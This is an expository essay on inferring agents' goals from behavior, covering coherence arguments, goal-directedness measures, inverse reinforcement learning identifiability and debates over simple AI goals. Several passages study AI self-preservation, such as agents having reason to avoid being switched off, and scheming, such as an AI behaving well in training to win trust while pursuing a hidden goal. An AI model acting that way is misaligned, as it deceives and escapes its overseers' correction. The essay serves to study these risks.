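Much of the writing on this restriction comes from a dispute over coherence arguments. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade it prefers. A trader can lead it around this circle repeatedly, taking three cents each time. According to coherence arguments, which build on such cases, an agent that avoids guaranteed losses must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on this basis that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, and many readers took this to mean that such agents will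 pursue goals.

Shah replied that every possible behavior maximizes some utility function. Let a history h be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy π earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. This is the action reward again, with whole histories in place of states. It fits a robot that only twitches. It also fits the agent that trades in circles, since a utility function over histories can favor a different fruit at each step.

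A commenter who had co-written a paper with an earlier version of the construction noted that it needs a correction when an agent can prolong its existence. Suppose π switches the agent off at the third step, but would carry on for seven more steps if the switch failed. Following π gives a total reward of 3. Refusing once and then following π gives 2 + 0 + 7 = 9, so a far-sighted planner would depart from the policy it is supposed to reproduce. The correction is to give no reward after the first departure, which reduces the second total to 2.

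In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct but had understated the issue's complexity. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's two definitions.

Restricting utility to states rules out some behavior. If utility depends only on which fruit the agent holds, and the agent may always keep what it has, then trading in circles forever is optimal only if all three fruits are equally good. Otherwise the agent would do better to stop at the best one. Several people answered Shah that the coherence arguments had always been about states of the world. Shah accepted that this was what they intended, but pointed out that the underlying theorem applies equally well to states and to histories, so the restriction rests on an intuition about AI systems and needs its own defense. Shah also doubted that "states" would be enough unless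 they were coarse descriptions limited to features people care about. For example, if the state includes the agent's money, a utility function that favors having fewer pennies makes circular trading optimal again.

Work by the AI researcher Alex Turner shows that most goals can give an agent a reason to stay on if utility depends only on what the agent observes, but not if it also depends on the agent's actions. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on for ten more steps, with two options at each. If utility depends only on observations, switching off leads to one possible future and staying on leads to as many as 1,024. With all 1,024 distinct and utilities assigned at random, the best future involves staying on 1,024 times out of 1,025. If utility also depends on actions, the choices the agent formally continues to make after it is off count too, even though they have no effect.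 Both branches then contain 1,024 histories, so neither has an advantage.

In the real world, it is hard to keep actions out of the reward function. Suppose the robot's state includes a log of its moves, and a reward function gives 1 in any state where the last logged move is the one π would have made. This reward depends only on the state, yet it gives the same rewards as R_π, one step later. The log could be an odometer, wheel marks on the floor or the robot's own memory. One commenter recommended a model with a firm boundary between agent and environment and no record of actions in the environment, setting aside that real agents are part of the world they act on. Restricting rewards to states rules out the action reward in such a model, but not for an agent that remembers what it did.

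A state can also contain too little. In the simplest version of the exerciser's day, the only states are morning and evening, and nothing the person does changes which comes next, so every policy earns the same reward if reward depends only on the state. To describe someone who wants a healthy heart, we have to add the heart to the state, and what we choose to add determines which outcome goals the person could have. Restricting rewards to states doesn't constrain the planner, so the indifferent planner and the negated pair still fit the behavior unless the observer also fixes a competent planner.

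Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior fits some utility function, but denies that an agent that looks coherent from outside must be coherent inside. In her example, two cars are parked in driveways with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

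Her other example is a program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with added morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. Some utility function prefers this sequence, but if the program actually values gym access and money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to reform its preferences. Grace expects reform to leave an agent's preferences close to where they started. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than come to want an intricate sequence of trades.

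Under this expectation, an agent that starts with action rules will keep them as long as they don't conflict. Grace grants something close to this. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. The pressure may come from its owner, who would never trade thirteen blue balls for a red one and finds on Tuesday that the agent has traded fifteen. She adds that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. If a creature has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, it isn't obvious that coherence arguments apply to it at all.

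Yudkowsky's reply to Shah relies on training. Most reinforcement learning environments grade later outcomes, so an agent that runs in circles scores badly, and training removes whatever preference over histories would have justified the circles. A commenter responded that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise missing from the coherence arguments, that the agent cares about outcomes. The commenter's example was a school stock-market game in which the students care only about making prices spell out their favorite numbers. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone else answered that these students would soon run out of money and leave the market to consistent traders. Yudkowsky's reply and this last one both rely on whatever grades or selects the agent to make it care about outcomes. An agent compressing its own rules would meet that condition only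 if grading or selection had already made it score outcomes, because a preference for short descriptions does not do this.

### Charging for the reward function

Even when the action reward is available, it explains very little, because it takes about as many bits to state as the policy itself. By contrast, a short goal like winning at chess explains a policy that is very hard to produce. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has based a measure of goal-directedness on this difference.

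Let ζ be an agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, and U its utility function. Kosoy says that a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some ζ and U such that every policy π′ expected to earn at least as much U as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

Here C is a measure of complexity, and ζ₀ is a default set of beliefs that gives more weight to simpler worlds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from that default. The simplest policy that does as well as π must be more complex than the beliefs and the goal combined, by at least g. The policy's score is the largest g that any choice of beliefs and goal allows.

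With the action reward, π is one of the policies that do as well as π. A short wrapper turns π into R_π, so C(U) and C(π) are almost the same and g is close to zero. Zero reward does no better, because under it every policy does as well as π, including "always go north." The negated goal also fails, because every policy earns at least as much as π of a quantity that π minimizes. A commenter asked whether the wrapper showed that no policy could be much more complex than its reward function. Kosoy answered that this holds only for contrived reward functions, which is exactly why the measure rules them out.

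Her first idea was to use ordinary description length for C, but then planning adds very little to g. If a policy is the best one for beliefs ζ and goal U, then "the best policy for ζ and U" describes it completely. That description takes K(ζ) + K(U) bits plus a constant for the planner, so g can't be much larger than the length of the planner. The robot's planner takes 1,000 bits, so g stays below about 1,000 bits whether the robot handles six layouts or six million.

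Counting computation removes this ceiling. Suppose an agent has one attempt at a lock with 200 two-way switches, and that 60 bits are enough to describe both the mechanism and the aim of opening it. If only description length counts, a program that tests every setting internally until it finds one that opens the lock might add 30 bits, so g is at most 30 however many switches there are. Kosoy's C also counts the size and memory of the circuit that runs the policy, and the time and memory needed to build that circuit. She takes the logarithm of the times, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. With one bit added per doubling of time, trying 2^200 settings adds about 200 bits, as does storing the right setting. If there is no quicker way to find the setting, every policy that opens the lock has a C of about 200, and g is about 200 − 60 = 140. With 2,000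 switches, g would be about 1,940.

Kosoy later realized that description length can work without a penalty for computation if the default beliefs are uncomputable. One example is the Solomonoff prior, a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses that no program can calculate exactly. The formula doesn't penalize an agent for holding these beliefs, since they match the default. But no program can implement the best policy for them, so the earlier shortcut isn't available and g can be infinite. Kosoy calls a policy with infinite g perfectly goal-directed. In this version such a policy has to be uncomputable, so real agents can only approach it.

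Changing the description language changes g by at most a constant. This improves on comparing pairs by length, where a few bits of notation could reverse the result, because a constant of twenty bits matters little when g is in the thousands. A high score doesn't necessarily identify the goal, but Kosoy conjectured that it nearly does. If a policy scores highly enough under two combinations of beliefs and goal, the best policy for the second should do almost as well by the first. She offered this against Armstrong's claim that behavior alone cannot reveal preferences. An objector replied that two different utility functions could still have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't always require knowing the goal. She has since said she thinks the conjecture as formally stated is false, though another version might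 work. She also left open how hard it would be to calculate g for a given policy.

When an agent compresses itself, a penalty on computation can favor storing an action rule instead of the goal. Once the agent has found the setting that opens the lock, storing a 200-bit rule for setting the switches is far easier in practice than searching through 2^200 possibilities again. The goal of opening the lock still best explains why the agent has that rule, but the agent no longer needs to represent the goal to follow the rule. A goal remains worth storing if the locks keep changing, as the walls do for the robot.

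### Comparing goals with goal-free explanations

The last approach builds on Dennett's intentional stance and asks whether assuming a goal helps to predict the agent at all.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a utility function U and constructs the most random policy that achieves each possible level of U. In the settings they study, these are the noisily rational policies π_β, with β running from perfect pursuit of U through random choice to perfect avoidance. The score is the improvement that the best of them offers over guessing:

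MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ], where the maximum is over β, the sum is over the agent's decisions d, s is the situation, and n is the number of options.

In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which holds cheese. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, and the model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

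A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure therefore doesn't rule out the negated pair, although MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random policies a negative score would separate the two cases. The measure also has the same problem with consistent lapses as noisy rationality. If the exerciser's goal is to complete as many workouts as possible, but they succeed once every morning and fail once every evening, β = 0 fits best and the score is zero.

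If the observer allowed the action reward, the measure would be useless, since every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer choose variables that exclude the actions, such as environment states, and look for goals defined on those. This again restricts goals to states, and it makes the score depend on which variables the observer thinks to include. They accept that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal in those variables.

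One experiment used a grid of four rows and ten columns with a cliff along the top edge, wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it, and a goal in the top right corner. The experiment widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The policy scored 37.8 with one goal square and 16.8 with three when measured against the reward function that had produced it. More policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. A neural network trained instead to find a utility function over states that predicted the same policies well gave average scores between 32.1 and 35.4. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted them better. The goal that best predicts a policy can therefore differ from the goal that produced it, even when the policy is optimal and the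 observer has excluded its actions.

Chance is an easy opponent, because a simple mechanism can also be very predictable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison harder. A device, in their terms, is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent is something that pursues a goal with occasional errors. A device is in effect the indifferent planner with zero reward, so their method sets one of the degenerate pairs against explanations with real goals. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

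P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability of the behavior across the listed agents, weighted by how plausible each agent is before the behavior is observed, and M_d is the same average for devices.

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four colored balloons. Each agent on the list has one of the balloons as its goal. Each device chooses its next move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its previous move, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 10^14 deterministic devices. The table gives the negative log probability of some of the paths, so a lower number means a better explanation.

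| Path | Devices | Agents | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Over 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 100,000 to 1 for an agent |

The wasteful path is stronger evidence of an agent than the efficient one, because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The results also depend on which agents and devices the observer lists. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the agents explained its path better than the devices only if the agents could change goals partway.

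The devices on this list were limited because they saw one cell at a time and could not plan. If the observer allows every program as a device and uses a simplicity prior, one of those programs contains a planner and the goal. The device explanation is then longer than the agent explanation by at most the length of an interpreter, the same bound that Kosoy found. Penalizing devices for running time causes the opposite problem. Agents face no such penalty for planning, so if every device can be rewritten as an agent, as the action reward allows, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal twice. A 20-bit goal would then count as 40 bits, and a million-bit action reward as two million. Doubling is a reasonable penalty, but no principle favors it over tripling.

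The answer also varies with the observer. Shah objects that many people's best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and that this is a fact about the people more than the laptop. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a frame of reference. An agent compressing itself does have a natural frame, namely what its own design can easily store and compute. It makes this kind of comparison whenever it replaces a table of rules with a planner and a target because the table has grown too long.

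A goal can win such a comparison without describing anything the system wants. One critic of utility-based definitions of agency considers a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. Each time the network computes an output, it can probably be said to minimize some fairly concise function. That function would have the form of a goal and might compress the network's behavior. But its terms would be weights and activations, so it would reveal little about the wants of the characters the model plays or the system's long-run behavior. The critic anticipated the reply that a meaningful utility function should be much shorter than the whole policy, but expected that approximate functions of this kind could also be shorter without being more informative.

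An older example is light, which in ordinary cases takes the quickest path between two points. The laws of reflection and refraction follow from this short principle. The ray's behavior is competent, and the principle concerns where the ray ends up and compresses an enormous range of behavior. Kosoy's measure would still give light a low score, because a simple local rule for how it bends at a surface does just as well with almost no computation. The transformer is harder to dismiss because no simple rule reproduces its behavior. Orseau and colleagues give a related case, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than its list of weights. A short goal can therefore be the best description of a system that only reacts.

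The table assumes that an observer or agent applies each constraint by itself.

| Constraint | What it excludes | What survives | Would an agent compressing itself meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent planner | Indifferent and anti-greedy planners; the negated pair; the real goal of an agent that makes mistakes | Action reward; zero reward as a tie | Partly, since it uses the planner it has, flaws included |
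| Reward depends only on states | Action reward, if states hold no record of actions | Indifferent planner; negated pair; action reward rewritten as a reward for certain records | Only if its design or training already scores outcomes |
| Charge for the reward's complexity, with computation counted | Action reward; zero reward; negated goal | Any other short goal that is hard to achieve and fits the policy | Not always, since storing an answer can be cheaper than searching for it again |
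| Comparison with goal-free explanations | Goals that predict no better than chance or a simple mechanism | Negated pair, unless the score has a sign; concise functions that describe no want | Yes, if its rules are numerous and planning is cheap |

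## Which outcome goal the rules are compressed into

If the rules are compressed into an outcome goal, even an observer who knows the planner exactly can't determine from behavior which goal it is, because many reward functions lead the same planner to the same policy. Two goals may also have led to the same actions in every situation so far but lead to different actions later.

### Reward shaping

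Give the robot a fifth move, which is to wait where it is, and suppose it earns 1 for every step that it begins in cell 37 and nothing for any other step. It is noisily rational with β = 1. It also discounts the future, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, with γ less than 1. In the standard version of this model, the values of actions and states are

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a),

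where E averages over the states s′ that the action may lead to, and the sum over actions is a smooth substitute for taking the best one. The probability of an action is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state at all, and that each choice yields a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. Suppose R and R′ both fit, with values V and V′. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the policy, and writing Φ for V − V′ leaves

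R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Two reward functions therefore produce the same noisy policy if and only if some function Φ of the state relates them in this way. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002. The added term is called reward shaping, and it leaves one free number per state. The robot's reward function has 500 numbers, one for each cell and move. Its policy fixes 400 of them, because the five probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identification results of this kind to worlds with infinitely many states and actions.

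Shaping works like a refundable deposit. At each step the agent pays Φ for the state it is in and receives Φ, discounted, for the state it reaches. The next payment cancels the last receipt, so over a whole path only the first payment remains, and no choice can affect that one. For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in cell 37 and 0 everywhere else:

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in cell 37 | 1 | 0 |
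| Enters cell 37 from a neighboring cell | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves cell 37 | 1 | −9 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Under R, the robot gets reward for being in the cell, while under R′ it gets reward for arriving and a penalty for leaving. As long as the building stays the same, the robot behaves the same way under both, and a helper with R′ would rank every plan for the robot exactly as a helper with R would. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that behavior determines how much better one policy is than another, even though it doesn't determine the reward. The ambiguity between R and R′ is much milder than the one about planners, which could lead a helper to do the opposite of what someone wants.

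Setting V to zero everywhere gives R(s, a) = ln π(a | s), the graded version of the action reward. Even an observer who knows that the planner is noisily rational therefore cannot rule out this reward.

### When the walls move

Shaping can do harm when the effects of actions change. Suppose the robot stores R′ as a table of states and actions, with an entry of 9 for going east from cell 36. Someone then builds a wall between cells 36 and 37. Going east now leaves the robot where it is, but the table still gives it 9 for each attempt. The robot would go around the wall if it used R, but with R′ it can collect a discounted total of 90 by pushing against the wall forever, compared with a single reward of 9 for entering cell 37 by another route.

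The problem arises because the table stores the old value of E[Φ(s′)]. If the robot recalculated the shaping term from the cell it actually reached, pushing against the wall would earn nothing and R′ would be harmless again. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of his field. People change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules mispredicts the new behavior. To predict it, an economist needs people's actual rewards, not just any rewards that fit their old behavior.

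A simplicity prior removes most of this ambiguity. An arbitrary Φ takes a hundred numbers to write down, so nearly all shaped versions of "1 in cell 37" are much longer than the original. The exceptions are versions with a short Φ, like the one in the table. The logarithm of the policy is also an exception if the robot already has a short program for its policy.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is a better restriction for this robot. If R and R′ both ignore the action, then Φ must have the same expected value in the next state whichever move the robot makes. One possible move is to wait in the current cell, so Φ must be the same in neighboring cells, and therefore in every cell the robot can reach. Shaping then adds only a constant. Kang notes that this depends on how actions move the agent between states, so the restriction doesn't limit shaping to a constant in every world.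 The argument also requires that the state contain no record of the robot's moves.

### Several environments and normalization

Without that restriction, an observer can watch the robot in a second environment. Each environment gives its own formula for the reward in terms of unknown values V, and both formulas must yield the same reward. For the robot, that makes 500 equations in 200 unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if 199 of these equations are independent, one fewer than the number of unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how two environments can fail to identify the reward. If shaping the true reward one way in the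 first environment and another way in the second produces the same false reward, that false reward fits the behavior in both.

Rolland and colleagues tried their test on a floor much like the robot's, with a hundred cells and four moves. They used two environments, one where a random step replaced the chosen move 40 percent of the time and one where it did so 20 percent of the time. Together, the two environments were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. A single environment was also enough when it had two agents that shared a reward function but discounted the future at different rates.

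Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe. Suppose the lights in a building go on and off on a timer. A robot that likes light gets more reward while they are on, but nothing it does affects them, so it behaves exactly like a robot that doesn't care about light. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when part of the state changes by itself like this. In a financial model in which a firm's productivity fluctuates at random, their equations gave 552 independent constraints, but full identification needed 799. Once they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and investment, the same observations determined it exactly.

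An observer who only wants to predict behavior doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward inferred from some environments will work in a new one if and only if watching an agent there wouldn't narrow down the reward further. In a grid with random wind, observations from four environments with different winds never identified the reward, but the inferred reward still gave the best policy for other winds. Similarly, the robot's preference for light doesn't affect its behavior until someone gives it control of the switch, and no earlier observation would help predict what it does then.

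Economists often use a normalization instead: they fix the reward of one action in every state by assumption, which leaves only one reward function. Kang's example, a study of when to replace bus engines, takes the cost of a new engine as given. The result depends on which action is fixed. If the observer assumes that waiting has zero reward in every cell, the calculation returns R′, the reward function that has the robot pushing against the wall. An outcome goal makes it valuable to stay once the outcome has been reached, so this assumption is false for the kind of goal the observer is looking for.

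### What the agent believes

So far we have also assumed that the observer knows what the agent expects its actions to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop this assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their agent has beliefs about what causes what, called a world model, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under those beliefs. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the world model. Bellot and colleagues assume only that the agent is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. They then ask what the agent will do after that environment changes.

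In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Out of every hundred patients, forty have a certain blood pressure. The first treatment cures all forty and the second cures twenty. A separate drug then gives the other sixty patients the same blood pressure, but nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment in that condition. In one possible world model, the first treatment fails on all sixty and the second cures them all, for totals of 40 and 80 cures. In another, the reverse happens, for totals of 100 and 20. Both models fit everything the observer has seen. The advantage the AI expects from the first treatment could therefore lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8 cures per patient, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even knowing its goal.

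The range depends on how common the new condition was before. If ninety patients in a hundred had already had that blood pressure, and the treatments cured them in the same proportions, the first treatment would cure at least 90 of the hundred and the second at most 55. The observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose the second. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bound for this kind of change cannot be improved. Whenever it fails to exclude a decision, that decision is better than the alternative in some world model that fits the data. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behavior.

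These figures assume that the AI is trying to cure people. It may instead have learned to pursue a proxy, another quantity that correlated with cures in the past. If the proxy is present in at least 90 percent of cures, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to cures, it runs from −1 to 1.

### Cell 37 or the charger

In all six of the robot's layouts, its charger stood in cell 37. The rules that lead to cell 37 therefore also lead to the charger, and "be at cell 37" and "be at the charger" summarize them equally well. The two summaries are also about the same length. Naming the cell takes 7 bits, and so does naming the charger if the robot keeps track of 128 kinds of object. With more layouts, both summaries would be shorter still compared with a list of rules, but neither would be favored over the other as long as the charger stayed in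 cell 37. Cao and colleagues point out that nobody can infer the reward of a state the agent never reaches, and the robot has never been in a layout with its charger anywhere else.

Only a layout with the charger in a different cell, say 82, can separate the two goals. Even then, the result may be ambiguous because of what the robot believes. If it goes to cell 82, it wants the charger. If it goes to cell 37, it may want that cell, or it may want the charger and not know that somebody has moved it. The observer has to make sure that the robot has seen the charger in its new place. (Researchers have trained agents that pursued the wrong one of two such targets.)

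When an observer tries to infer whether a robot's goal is the charger or cell 37, there is a correct answer, even though the data don't yet determine it. A robot that is only now compressing its rules into a goal has no existing answer to discover, because it didn't already have either goal. Whichever it adopts will determine where it goes when the charger moves. If only simplicity decides, the choice depends on how the robot represents the building. With 1,024 kinds of object, specifying the charger would take 10 bits, and specifying cell 37 would take 3 bits fewer. A robot that plans every trip around its battery might have a much shorter code for the charger, which would reverse the result. The designer presumably cares a great deal whether the robot ends up at the charger, but that doesn't affect the length of either description.

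### Simplicity relative to a world model

The robot's choice illustrates the claim in *Value systematization* that the simplicity of a value depends on the concepts an agent already uses. Ngo's example is that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods.

Suppose an agent's world model contains a million concepts. Picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, whether it is power, human flourishing or a particular arrangement of atoms. An efficient code would give shorter names to concepts the agent uses more often. A concept that accounts for one use in a thousand could have a 10-bit name, while one used a thousand times less often would need 20 bits. Power might then have a shorter name than the arrangement of atoms, even though a physicist would need far more words to define power.

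Ngo uses this idea to question Yudkowsky's well-known thought experiment in which an AI comes to want only to fill the universe with some tiny molecular pattern, or "squiggle," that means nothing to people. Ngo argues that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, not just the lowest. The goal of "maximizing power" would probably be fairly simple for it and much closer to its original values than squiggles are. "Maximizing human flourishing" might be nearly as good a candidate.

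The same starting values can also be summarized in several ways. Ngo suggests that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. But one that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to desire high reward in training. That goal is very simple during training but has no clear meaning afterwards, so Ngo expects further systematization to favor values that apply more widely.

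### The argument for extremely simple goals

Ngo later set out the case for squiggles, without endorsing it. The first premise is that intelligence consists largely in finding patterns, so more intelligent agents have more compressed representations. The second is that the simplest goals add up separate contributions from many small parts and apply everywhere. A goal that adds up its parts doesn't have to describe how they interact. A goal limited to one room has to define a room, including borderline cases, whereas "everywhere the agent could ever reach" has a fairly precise physical definition. If compression continues as intelligence grows, goals should move toward counting copies of some small pattern across the universe. Ngo compares the end point to an extreme form of utilitarianism that would fill the universe with whatever matter produces the most pleasure.

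The two arguments use different measures of a goal's complexity. An agent that already has the concept of human flourishing can name it as a goal in a few bits. But a concept that is good enough for predicting people may not settle whether a simulated person, or a contented but heavily sedated person, is flourishing. An agent that pursues the goal hard will run into such cases, and deciding each one separately takes more bits. A molecular pattern may take more bits to name, but it leaves fewer cases to decide. Which goal is simpler therefore depends on whether the bits needed for these decisions are counted, and neither argument provides a way to measure them.

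One commenter objected that a shorter representation of a goal doesn't make it a different goal. Suppose an AI wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10, and then learns the concept of an even number. It can now describe its goal in fewer bits, but it will still pick the same numbers. Ngo replied that new concepts don't always match old goals exactly. Someone with a goal about air who learns that air is about 78 percent nitrogen and 21 percent oxygen has to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts. They may find it more natural to adopt a goal about gases in general. This reply gives a reason why goals would change as an agent learns, but not why the agent would choose the simplest replacement over the closest one.

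Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent creatures represent more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't even understand. So each goal might become shorter to represent even as the whole collection grew. Ngo partly accepted this kind of objection in a follow-up. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed, but remembering them is quicker. Ngo therefore replaced the first premise with the claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic, meaning that a few basic ideas organize the rest. An agent could then have a simple fundamental goal and still store many others.

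An AI that made squiggles would score badly in training. But according to the argument, an AI with almost any far-reaching goal could see that behaving well for now would make people trust it. Its behavior would then hardly depend on its goal, so nothing would stop a preference for simplicity from shrinking the goal. *Value systematization* draws the opposite conclusion. If a hidden goal rarely affects what the AI does, it might be simpler to drop that goal and be motivated by human values directly. Suppose "make squiggles" takes 10 bits and "help people" takes 30. The squiggle goal is shorter, but an AI that has it must also repeatedly work out that helping people is currently the best way to get squiggles. If the AI already has a general planner, this reasoning may add few bits, though it takes time. If the reasoning needs special machinery, helping people directly could be simpler overall.

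The objection Ngo takes most seriously is conservatism, the idea that the AI would resist having its goals replaced with squiggles, however intelligent it became. This objection is much weaker against goals close to the AI's original ones, such as power for an AI that already valued resources.

A defender of the thought experiment replied that squiggles don't have to be simple or small. The goal might be to build giant mechanical clocks, or something more complicated than anything people want. Small patterns are still likely, because an agent that scores one point for each clock will make the smallest clocks that count so that it can make more of them. The defender put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at roughly one in four, and thought this estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. On this view, the danger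 is that the AI's goal would be worthless to people, whether it is simple or complicated.

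## What trained models show about simplicity and goals

Predictions that an AI will end up wanting squiggles or power depend on training favoring simple goals. A trained network is a list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and researchers measure its simplicity in several ways:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Program length | The bits in the shortest program that does what the network does |
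| Parameter count | The weights the network uses to do it |
| Parameter volume | The share of all possible weight settings that would do it |
| Weight size | How large the weights are, usually the sum of their squares |

In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two measures of simplicity, program length and parameter count. He mostly uses parameter count, because it avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and because parameters are limited during training. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simpler only because it is more likely. If anyone in a town might be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more likely than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog," and some people would therefore call it simpler. In that sense, "training favors simple goals" is true by definition,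 whatever goals training favors.

Program length, parameter count and weight size can disagree as measures of simplicity. A short program can carry out a search by running a single loop a thousand times. A network that passes its input once through a stack of layers has to carry out each successive step in a different layer, with different weights, so the same search may need a great many parameters. Language models partly avoid this because they take the text they have already produced as input and apply the same weights again for each new word. Weight size can differ even when two networks compute the same thing. A network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b can compute 4x with a = b = 2 or with a = 4 and b = 1. The squares of the weights add up to 8 in the first case and 17 in the second, so a penalty on that sum favors the equal weights.

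Carlsmith's main reason for expecting training to favor a low parameter count is that the weights saved can be used for other tasks that earn reward. He also cites some experimental evidence on parameter volume, from Mingard's work on networks that map many binary inputs to one binary output. When the weights of these networks are random, simpler functions turn up more often, so the bias toward simplicity exists before training begins.

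The Levin bound seems to explain this. By this theorem, random weights produce a function f with probability at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where c doesn't depend on f. This looks just like a simplicity prior, but Carlsmith suspects that the theorem may be nearly trivial. Anyone who knows how the weights were drawn can give short codes to the functions that come up most often, so a bound of this kind might hold for any way of drawing them. Mingard disagrees, and Carlsmith says he hasn't studied the result in depth.

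However, developers usually start from a model pretrained on text rather than from random weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that experts at many tasks lie densely around the weights of such a model and can be found by making random changes to the weights and testing the results. This suggests that what training can easily reach depends on where it starts. It is not evidence of an outcome goal or a broad disposition, because a model can do a task well without having a goal.

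Even a strong bias toward simple functions might not extend to goals. Such a bias may help networks predict the world because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't apply to goals, since (leaving aside some forms of moral realism) there is no true goal for a simple guess to match. A bias toward simple goals would be like preferring simple moral theories without believing that any moral theory is true.

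### The cost of storing a goal

Carlsmith also estimates how much capacity a network could save by having a simple goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, and uses at most 1 percent of its parameters to do so. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters. If the simplest possible goal took one parameter, a model with that goal instead of honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of its capacity.

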